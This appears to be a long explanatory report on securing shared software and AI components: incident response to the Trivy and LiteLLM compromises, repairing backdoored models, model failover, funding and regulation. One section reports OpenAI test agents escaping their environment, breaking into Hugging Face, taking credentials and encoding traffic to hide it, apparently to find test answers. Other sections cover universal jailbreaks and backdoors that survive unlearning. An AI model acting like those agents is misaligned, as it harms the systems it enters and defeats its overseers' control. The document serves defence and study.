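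Reuse also changes how testers should score a slow attack. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes giving less weight to successes that take more steps. This weighting is sensible when the attacker must repeat the whole search for each victim, but it understates the danger of an attack that somebody finds once and publishes. In a simulation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), once somebody releases a universal jailbreak, every attacker can continue as if the safeguard did not exist. Testers of a shared safeguard should therefore try each successful attack on several customers' systems and measure how long the supplier takes to block it for all of them.

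## Responding when a shared component is compromised

When a supplier announces that one of its releases was malicious, each customer has to find out whether it ran that release and what the malware could reach. The thief may already be using what he took, so the customer has to act before it knows everything. For software, the work has six steps:

1. Find the systems that took the bad version. Everything else depends on this list, so it should come from records of what machines downloaded and ran, not only from their settings. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the advisory on the March attack on the Trivy scanner, gives an example. Some projects had pinned an old version of one Trivy component by its hash, but that component fetched a second one without a fixed version and got malware. The search has failed if a machine that is not on the list contacts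 the attacker's servers.
2. Isolate them. This stops further theft and cuts the malware off from new instructions. On developers' own computers, the malicious Trivy program kept checking an address for more code. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), that address led to a joke video on 20 March but was delivering a new malicious program by 22 March. Isolation has failed if the machine still makes outside connections or the malware turns up on its neighbours.
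3. Revoke every credential they could reach. A stolen key works from any computer, so disconnecting the victim's machine does not stop the thief. The company shouldn't wait for proof that he took a particular key. It should then try each old credential, and if one still works, the step has failed.
4. Rebuild from a clean state. Deleting a package does not delete what the package installed. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes researchers at the security firm Sonatype, who say that rebuilding is often the safest course. The clean copy must date from before the attacker's first access, which may be weeks before anyone noticed him. If an unknown program or account reappears, the copy was not clean or the attacker still has a way in.
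5. Look for use of the stolen keys. Revoking a key does not undo what the thief did with it, and he may have used it to create an account of his own. The company should search its providers' logs for new accounts, unfamiliar locations and unusual spending, starting from the first moment of exposure. An empty result means little if the logs don't go back that far. Unexplained activity after the search shows that it missed something.
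6. Tell those downstream. They have to repeat all of these steps, and for that they need the affected versions, exact times, file hashes and the kinds of credential at risk. The warning has failed if customers go on running the bad version.

Some of this work overlaps. The company should cancel exposed credentials at once, but install the replacements only on machines it has rebuilt, because malware on an infected machine would read the new ones. A short warning should go out to customers as soon as the supplier can name the bad version.

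### How Trivy's attackers kept their access

Aqua Security replaced Trivy's credentials after an earlier break-in, and the attackers still came back twice. Its own account gives this timeline, with times in UTC:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers exploit a mistake in the settings of Trivy's automated builds and take a privileged access token |
| 1 March | Trivy's team discloses the break-in and replaces credentials, but some old ones still work |
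| 19 March, about 17:43 | The attackers redirect 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, and all seven of setup-trivy, to malicious code, and start the release of a malicious Trivy 0.69.4 |
| 19 March, about 20:38 | The team identifies the attack and begins removing the malicious files |
| 20 March | Aqua publishes safe versions and advice for users |
| 22 March, about 16:00 | The attackers publish two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a registry of container images |
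| 22 March, about 21:40 | Aqua finds that they have made some of its internal repositories public |
| 1 April | Aqua reports that its investigation is almost complete |

(The components trivy-action and setup-trivy run and install the scanner in other projects' automated builds.)

Aqua has given two slightly different explanations for the failure in March. In its blog, the company says the replacement was incomplete and left some credentials valid. In its GitHub advisory, it adds that the team did not revoke all the credentials at the same time. Replacing them took a few days, during which the attackers could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets.

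Suppose token A can read the place where a project stores its other credentials, including token B. The team replaces B on Monday and A on Wednesday. On Tuesday the intruder uses A to read the new B. By the end of Wednesday, none of the original credentials works and the team's checklist is complete, but the intruder still has a valid token, the new B.

Outside evidence fits this explanation. The security firm BoostSecurity first reported that Aqua had never replaced the token of the service account the attackers later used, then corrected itself. Six scheduled jobs that relied on the token had failed between 28 February and 1 March and then started working again, as they would if Aqua had replaced it. If Aqua did replace the token, the attackers probably obtained the new one. But Aqua says only that they could have read new secrets this way, and the account might have had another token that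 nobody replaced.

The safer method is to revoke all credentials at once, accept that builds will stop, and then issue new ones from a clean machine. If builds can't stop completely, the team should begin with the credentials that can read or create others. A team that has already replaced its credentials one by one has to start again, because it can't tell which of the new ones the intruder has seen.

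The response on 19 March was quick but less complete than Aqua's timeline suggests. Aqua dates containment to 20:38, but according to the advisory, trivy-action remained dangerous until about 05:40 the next morning. A user who checked only builds from before 20:38 would have missed the last nine hours of exposure. On 22 March the attackers published malicious images using Docker Hub credentials they had stolen separately, so closing their route through GitHub did not prevent this. The attack on LiteLLM followed on 24 March.

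GitHub's feature for making releases permanent complicated the repair because it also locked the tags that the attackers had redirected. Aqua could not restore the old names, so it published the genuine versions under new ones. Users who needed an old version had to edit their settings.

The advisory also explains how to verify that a copy of Trivy is genuine. Users check the signature and then its date, which for version 0.69.2 is 1 March. That date rules out a file that the attackers made on 19 March, the day of the malicious release. It is weaker evidence that version 0.69.2 was clean, because the attackers had already entered the build system in late February.

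Aqua could not write to everyone affected, because an open-source project has no list of its users. Other companies helped spread the warning. Docker, which runs Docker Hub, told its customers in *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) which image tags were affected and between what times. The blogger Robert complains that Aqua took 13 days to provide a useful level of detail. The advice of 20 March was enough for users to remove the malware and replace their keys, so the delay probably mattered more to people investigating what the thieves had done.

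### Repairing a model that learned from poisoned data

A company can remove malicious code by deleting the package that contains it, but deleting a poisoned dataset does not undo its effect on models already trained on it. The developer also has to trace any models that other people fine-tuned or distilled from those models. Documents that an assistant only looks up are easier to deal with. Removing one from the database takes effect with the next request, unless an agent has copied its contents into its saved notes.

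Rolling back means returning to a version of the model from before it was trained on the poisoned data. This works well if the poison arrived during fine-tuning, since the clean base model still exists. It rarely works if the poison arrived during pretraining. If 250 planted documents are scattered at random through the training data, the first appears on average after 1/251, or 0.4%, of the run, so the last clean checkpoint would be almost untrained. An older model trained on an earlier snapshot of the web may be usable, but only if the snapshot was taken before the attacker planted anything.

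Further training on clean data takes little compute and does not require knowing the trigger, but it may leave the backdoor almost untouched, as Hu and colleagues found with their command-line agents. *DUP* (2025), a paper on repairing language models, notes that fine-tuning only a small set of added weights has a limited ability to remove deeply embedded backdoors. Its method trains a copy of the model to disagree with the original on examples that a detector has flagged as poisoned, so the repair depends on the detector finding the poisoned examples.

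Unlearning is training aimed at removing one particular behaviour, and it works best when the defender knows the attack. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, studied CLIP image models and found that the weight changes behind a backdoor were largely separate from those behind the model's ordinary abilities. When they knew the attack, they could erase the backdoor almost completely and keep 96% of normal accuracy on average. At that rate, a model that had been right 80% of the time would fall to about 77%.

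A defender usually doesn't know the trigger that activates a backdoor. *BackFlush* (2026) proposes that the defender plant another backdoor and then train it out, and reports that this also removes backdoors that were already there. One version of the method made the model less useful, while another, which rotates the model's internal representations of the planted examples, preserved its usefulness.

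*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) planted several backdoors in models including Llama 3.1 8B and removed them one at a time. Training out one often suppressed others, including some of a different kind. But two triggers, the names Alice and Bob, kept working almost every time unless the training targeted that kind of trigger. The paper suggests that removing one backdoor suppresses another when both require similar changes to the weights. If this is right, an attacker can look for a backdoor that has little in common with the ones defenders are likely to practise on.

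Whoever carries out the unlearning can also sabotage it. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes how someone with full access to the process can make a model appear to have forgotten something but still reproduce it when a trigger is present. The attack requires a lot of access, but a contractor or an intruder who is still inside the developer's systems could have it. Repairs to a model should therefore begin only after the computers used for them are clean.

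Retraining from scratch on clean data removes the poison completely if the developer finds all of it. As a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. The following cost estimates use that rule and assume a processor that completes 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $2.50 an hour.

| Work | Processor hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens | 14,000 | $35,000 |
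| Retrain 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million | $11 million |
| Fine-tune the 70-billion model on 100 million tokens | 29 | $70 |

These costs cover only computing, not staff, failed runs, or later training and testing. Everyone who adapted the old model must also adapt the new one. The difference in cost still explains why developers will be tempted to fine-tune. A developer who knows the trigger can test whether a cheap repair worked. One who doesn't can reasonably use such a repair to keep a low-risk product running, but should not treat it as grounds for giving the model access to commands or payments.

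### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could attack software when the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face through its system for processing datasets. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the answers to the test. They were inside its systems from 11 July until the company cut off their access on 13 July.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises Hugging Face's technical report, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The agents got into production clusters, an internal database and a small number of source-code repositories, and obtained credentials, including some that gave permission to change code. Security controls blocked 84 attempts to read stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one secret that held 136 keys.

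The agents read much less customer material. According to the company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), they opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection to the test, and read operational records of searches. Hugging Face found that no other customer-facing models, datasets, packages or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site) were affected.

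Hugging Face was more careful in its first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. It said it had verified that its own packages and container images were clean, but for public models, datasets and Spaces it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes several of the checks that followed. Staff compared the published packages and images with their expected hashes, searched the source code for unauthorised changes, and used network records to look for large transfers out of the database.

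Each check has a limit. Matching hashes prove little if the intruder could also alter the expected ones, and network records show only the traffic that was logged. A plain search of the logs found just a quarter of the secrets that investigators later recovered, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Dubach points out that the agents may have been able to make an unauthorised release even though none occurred. They apparently wanted test answers, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a saboteur would have done with the same permissions. Users who had pinned a model to a particular commit and kept their own hashes from before July could check their copies without relying on Hugging Face's findings.

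Hugging Face closed the weakness, revoked the affected credentials and started replacing others as a precaution. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a review of the incident, reports on the website of the training organisation SANS that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had left code from their test across the systems, and staff could not distinguish it from real malware.

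Three days after cutting off the agents, Hugging Face advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, and promised to contact affected customers directly. The advice was sensible even without evidence that anyone's token had leaked, because replacing a token takes little effort and the investigation was unfinished. The company later corrected details in its description of the attack, including how long it lasted and what the five datasets contained.

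### Switching to another model

During the investigation, Hugging Face also could not use the hosted models it had planned to rely on, because their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack code. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it ran on its own machines. It says that the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, and that no stolen credentials left its systems.

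More often, a product loses its model because the provider has an outage, withdraws the model or shuts it down after a compromise. Customers cannot repair a hosted model, so they need a substitute. Suppose two providers are each unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both will be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If a shared cloud host causes a tenth of each provider's downtime, both will be down together for more than four hours a year.

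A popular provider's failure also sends its customers to the same few substitutes. If one provider serves 60% of a market and fails, and another serves the other 40% and can handle a quarter more than its normal traffic, the second can take on only a sixth of the first one's traffic. A company can avoid this shortage by reserving capacity in a contract or by having a model it can run itself.

A gateway such as LiteLLM makes it easy to change models, but if an attacker has compromised the gateway, changing the model behind it does not remove the attacker. The company needs a way to reach the substitute model without going through the gateway, using API keys that the gateway has never held.

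A company can switch to any model that does the same job after an outage, but after an attack on the model itself, the substitute may have the same flaw, especially if the two share a base model or teacher model. The company should therefore test the attack on the substitute before switching. If the attack works there too, the product should fall back on ordinary software or people until someone fixes the flaw.

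After the July breach, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, recommended testing a substitute model and recovery from clean images within a month, and holding an exercise within the quarter. The shop with the refund assistant could rehearse a switch like this:

1. Send a small share of ordinary requests to the substitute every day. This reveals expired keys and instructions that only the main model understands.
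2. Give both models the same set of past refunds and known attacks. The substitute should meet the same standard as the main model.
3. Block the main provider without warning the staff on duty. Record how long the switch takes, how many requests fail and whether any traffic still goes to the old provider.
4. Repeat the exercise as a compromise. The staff must now revoke the old keys, bypass the gateway and keep the main model switched off even though it appears to work. An automatic system designed for outages would switch back to it.
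5. Test the unusual tasks as well, such as reading malicious code. A provider that answers every routine question may still refuse these.
6. Switch off both models. The shop should know how many refunds its staff can handle by hand, and which ones can wait.

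## Paying for and regulating the protection of common components

Suppose 1,000 firms use the same package, and each expects to lose $500 from a flaw that costs $50,000 to fix. The fix would save them $500,000 in total, but a firm that paid for it alone would spend $50,000 to save $500. Each firm does better to wait for somebody else to pay, which economists call free riding, but if they all wait, nobody fixes the flaw.

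Not every firm has to contribute. If more than 100 firms split the $50,000 cost of the fix equally, each pays less than $500 and comes out ahead. But each member would save more by leaving if the others kept paying. A firm would pay for the whole fix alone only if it expected to lose more than $50,000 without it, which helps explain why very large technology companies fund so much open-source security.

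### When one firm's precautions depend on another's

Firms may also neglect their own protection. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, study airlines that screen their own passengers' bags but also carry bags from other airlines. In their example with two firms, a disaster costs 1,000. An unprotected firm has a 10% chance of causing its own disaster and a 20% chance of passing one to the other firm. Protection costs 95 and removes only the risks that originate within the protected firm. The table shows one firm's expected cost.

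| | Other firm protects | Other firm does not |
|---|---|---|
| This firm protects | 95 | 295 |
| This firm does not | 100 | 280 |

Protection costs each firm 95. If the other firm protects itself, protection saves 100 and is worth buying. If the other firm doesn't, protection saves only 80, less than it costs, because one time in five the disaster would have come from the other firm anyway. Two outcomes are therefore stable. Either both firms protect themselves and pay 95 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280.

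The problem is worse in computer networks, because one infected machine can reach all the others. With the same numbers and no other machine protected, protecting one machine among ten is worth 100 × 0.8⁹, or about 13, and protecting one among 20 is worth about 1.4. LiteLLM was in a similar position in March, when it lost its publishing token through a scanner that another company had failed to secure.

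A small intervention can be enough to change the outcome. In the two-firm example, charging unprotected firms slightly more than 15 makes protection the cheaper choice whatever the other firm does. Persuading one firm to protect itself also works, since the other then gains by following. Kunreuther and Heal doubt that ordinary insurance would have this effect, because an insurer pays for its own customer's loss whoever caused it. Its premium discount for taking precautions therefore leaves out the benefit to other firms. Liability has a similar problem, since it is often hard to prove where the damage began.

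The model treats the chance of an attack as fixed, but a deliberate attacker reacts to what he sees. Kunreuther and Heal make this point about burglar alarms. A visible alarm on one house sends the burglar to a neighbour, while a hidden device, such as a tracker in a car, discourages theft across the whole area. Visible security at one company may likewise move an attack to another user of the same package, whereas fixing the package protects both companies.

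### Protection at the source

A registry can protect all its users without each of them having to act. Since the start of 2024, PyPI has required two-factor login from everyone who publishes packages, although the stolen upload token in the March attack worked without a login. Trusted reporters can trigger an automatic quarantine, and ordinary users can report malicious packages through a button on PyPI's website. Users sent 13 such reports about the malicious LiteLLM releases.

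In July 2026 PyPI also began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old. A Python release can contain several files for different computers and versions of Python, and until then a project could add files to a release years after publishing it. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release, and users who had pinned the version number without a hash might have installed it. According to *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), PyPI knows of no attacker who used this method.

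The proposal to stop projects from adding files to old releases dated from January 2024, but it stalled because some projects did this to support new versions of Python. After the March attacks, PyPI's staff found that only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Across the whole registry, 1,295 projects had added any file that late in about a year, according to the discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*. These projects can publish a new version instead, so the rule would cause them little trouble. It would not have stopped either attack on LiteLLM, though, because both attackers published new versions.

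The Python Developer Tooling Handbook describes Mike Fiedler as PyPI's only full-time safety employee, helped by a few volunteers and outside researchers. In 2025 people published 3.9 million new files on PyPI, or about 10,700 a day. Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, pays for Fiedler's job and that of Seth Larson, who works on Python security more widely and wrote the 14-day rule.

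Money for maintainers is unevenly spread. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, compares the Linux Foundation's $292 million in 2024 with the Apache Software Foundation's $2.4 million. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, reports that seven AI and cloud businesses gave $12.5 million in March 2026 to help maintainers assess and repair flaws. Split among the 680 projects to which Anthropic has since reported flaws, that would be about $18,000 each. In August Anthropic announced a further $35 million for open-source security, which The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) describes as credits. Such credits normally pay for the use of a company's models, not for a maintainer's time.

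There is little evidence of how much this funding improves security. The 14-day rule has a measured cost but no measured benefit, because nobody had used the attack it prevents. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* suggests using automatic scores of projects' security practices to study the effects of funding.

Some payments have added to maintainers' workload. The data-transfer tool curl ended its rewards for reported flaws in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports written with AI. Google suspended a similar programme from 1 October, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. These schemes paid people to find flaws when there were too few people to check and repair them.

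### AI models that find flaws for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic extended it to about 150 more organisations in June. OpenAI runs comparable programmes called Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak.

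Companies that scanned their own code made rapid progress. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about the first month, and that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. These companies employ people who can repair what the model finds.

Repairs in open-source software have been much slower. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals up to 2 November for its own scans:

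| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models produced possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the reported flaws. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.6% of all the possible flaws. The ledger reveals a finding's details only when its disclosure period ends, so it probably omits many recent patches.

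The 12% is the fairer measure of how maintainers have responded, because they cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported to them. The 0.6% is closer to a measure of what the whole search has publicly achieved. Even the 12% may understate what maintainers will eventually fix, since Anthropic added 4,613 entries to the ledger between September and November and usually allows 90 days for a repair. However, only 15 more findings were marked as fixed in that time.

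Maintainers have a large backlog of flaws reported by Anthropic. In June, Anthropic's dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws. At the average rate of repair since then, maintainers would need three to four years to clear the remaining 4,458 reports, even if no new ones arrived. Some of those reports will need no patch, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside review.

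### How good the reports are

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), that figure includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, so it overstates how many reports lead to useful work. Anthropic also lowered some of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates.

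In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight to maintainers who sign up. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that, of 97 serious findings tested from an early version, 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was wrong.

Maintainers' own experiences vary. The Russian article *Anthropic выпустила ИИ-сканер уязвимостей для открытого кода* (2026) says wolfSSL, an encryption library, received 74 reports, of which only two were false. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, credited the scanner with helping to find one of the project's most serious flaws in years. But in November he had analysed 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. The test covered only serious findings, which may explain part of the difference.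 The model also labels some things as security flaws that maintainers do not consider flaws in their software.

Maintainers have to spend time on even accurate reports. Security reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, whose encryption software runs on a large share of the world's servers, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

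One remedy is for people who report flaws to do more of the work before contacting a project. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. In July, the US government announced Gold Eagle, a national clearinghouse for flaws.

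### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

The duplicates Torvalds complained about suggest that an attacker with a similar model would find many of the same flaws, so leaving them undiscovered is becoming less safe. But patches also help attackers. The Atlantic Council cites Anthropic's estimate that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's similar argument that AI agents can work from public clues even before a project announces a flaw.

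Suppose a flaw would remain for five years unless defenders found it, and attackers have a 10% chance of finding it each year. Over five years, they have a 41% chance of finding it while every user is exposed. If defenders find it first and publish a patch after two months, attackers have less than a 2% chance of finding it before the patch. Suppose they then have a 50% chance of building an attack from the patch, which works only on users who haven't installed it. If 30% of users are still exposed, the average user's risk falls from 41% to about 17%. If 90% are still exposed, it rises to 46%. With these invented numbers, early discovery reduces the average risk as long as at least a fifth of users have updated before the attack arrives.

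Companies are often slow to install fixes. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) cites an estimate by the security firm Tuskira, which sells products for this problem, that companies typically install a fix three to five months after the flaw is privately disclosed. Though this figure was not measured, finding flaws before attackers do is much less useful when users install fixes slowly.

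Garrity says that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws that Glasswing found, although his data would not include undetected attacks. On balance, early access for defenders is probably worthwhile, especially for companies that can repair and update their own software. Volunteer projects would now benefit more from more money for repairs than from more scanning.

### What the law requires

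Laws can require companies to take precautions they would otherwise leave to others. Some of the main European rules cover individual products, while others cover a whole sector's dependence on a supplier.

| Rule | Main duty | Applies from | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Protect the system against data poisoning, poisoned pretrained components and adversarial examples, where appropriate | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | One system |
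| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Keep the model and its infrastructure adequately secure | 2 August 2025 | One model |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Report actively exploited flaws and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours | 11 September 2026 | One product |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | Design products securely, check their components and repair flaws | 11 December 2027 | One product |
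| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Accept oversight if designated as critical to finance; banks must also assess their dependence on suppliers | 17 January 2025 | A sector's suppliers |
| UK critical third parties regime | Meet regulators' standards on resilience and incidents once the Treasury designates the supplier | 1 January 2025 | A sector's suppliers |

The AI Act's duty to address poisoning applies to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it probably wouldn't cover the shop's refund assistant. A provider covered by this duty must protect its own system, but the duty doesn't limit how many other providers build on the same base model.

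The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to addressing free riding. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. It does not have to pay the maintainer, and volunteers who give software away outside any business do not have a manufacturer's duties. The reporting duty that began in September 2026 applies only to flaws that attackers are already using, so it would not cover most of the flaws Glasswing has found.

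DORA and the British rules directly address supplier concentration. The EU's first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but none whose main business is AI models. Both regimes are designed for firms that sell services to banks, so they are poorly suited to a free package or registry that thousands of banks might use without a contract. They also don't require banks to use different suppliers. DORA allows a bank to plan to use several, and requires an exit plan for services that support its critical functions.

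### Should regulators require variety?

Supporters of requiring a variety of components argue that companies will not provide enough of it themselves. A bank that chooses the most popular model considers its own risk but not the damage to everyone else if all banks fail together. Geer and colleagues proposed a 50% limit on any one operating system to correct this. A limit would also make each component a less attractive target.

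Opponents point out that variety costs money and that somebody has to defend every additional component. Suppose a sector spends its whole security budget on one component and keeps the yearly chance of a compromise at 2%. If it splits the money between two equally popular components, and each has an independent 5% chance of compromise, its expected losses rise to two and a half times what they were. The chance of losing both in the same year is only 0.25%, so total failures become rarer but partial ones more frequent. Volunteer maintainers are already short of time, and a rule requiring companies to adopt a second, less popular package could leave them relying on a project with a single maintainer.

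A legal requirement to use more than one supplier is easiest to justify where all firms failing at once would be intolerable, as in payments, and where well-funded alternatives already exist. Elsewhere, it makes more sense to spend the money on protecting the common component and require companies to show that they can switch. A rule that only counted suppliers could fail, since a bank could comply by buying two products built on the same base model. A regulator would need to know where each model came from, but the G7's proposed records of model lineage are still voluntary.
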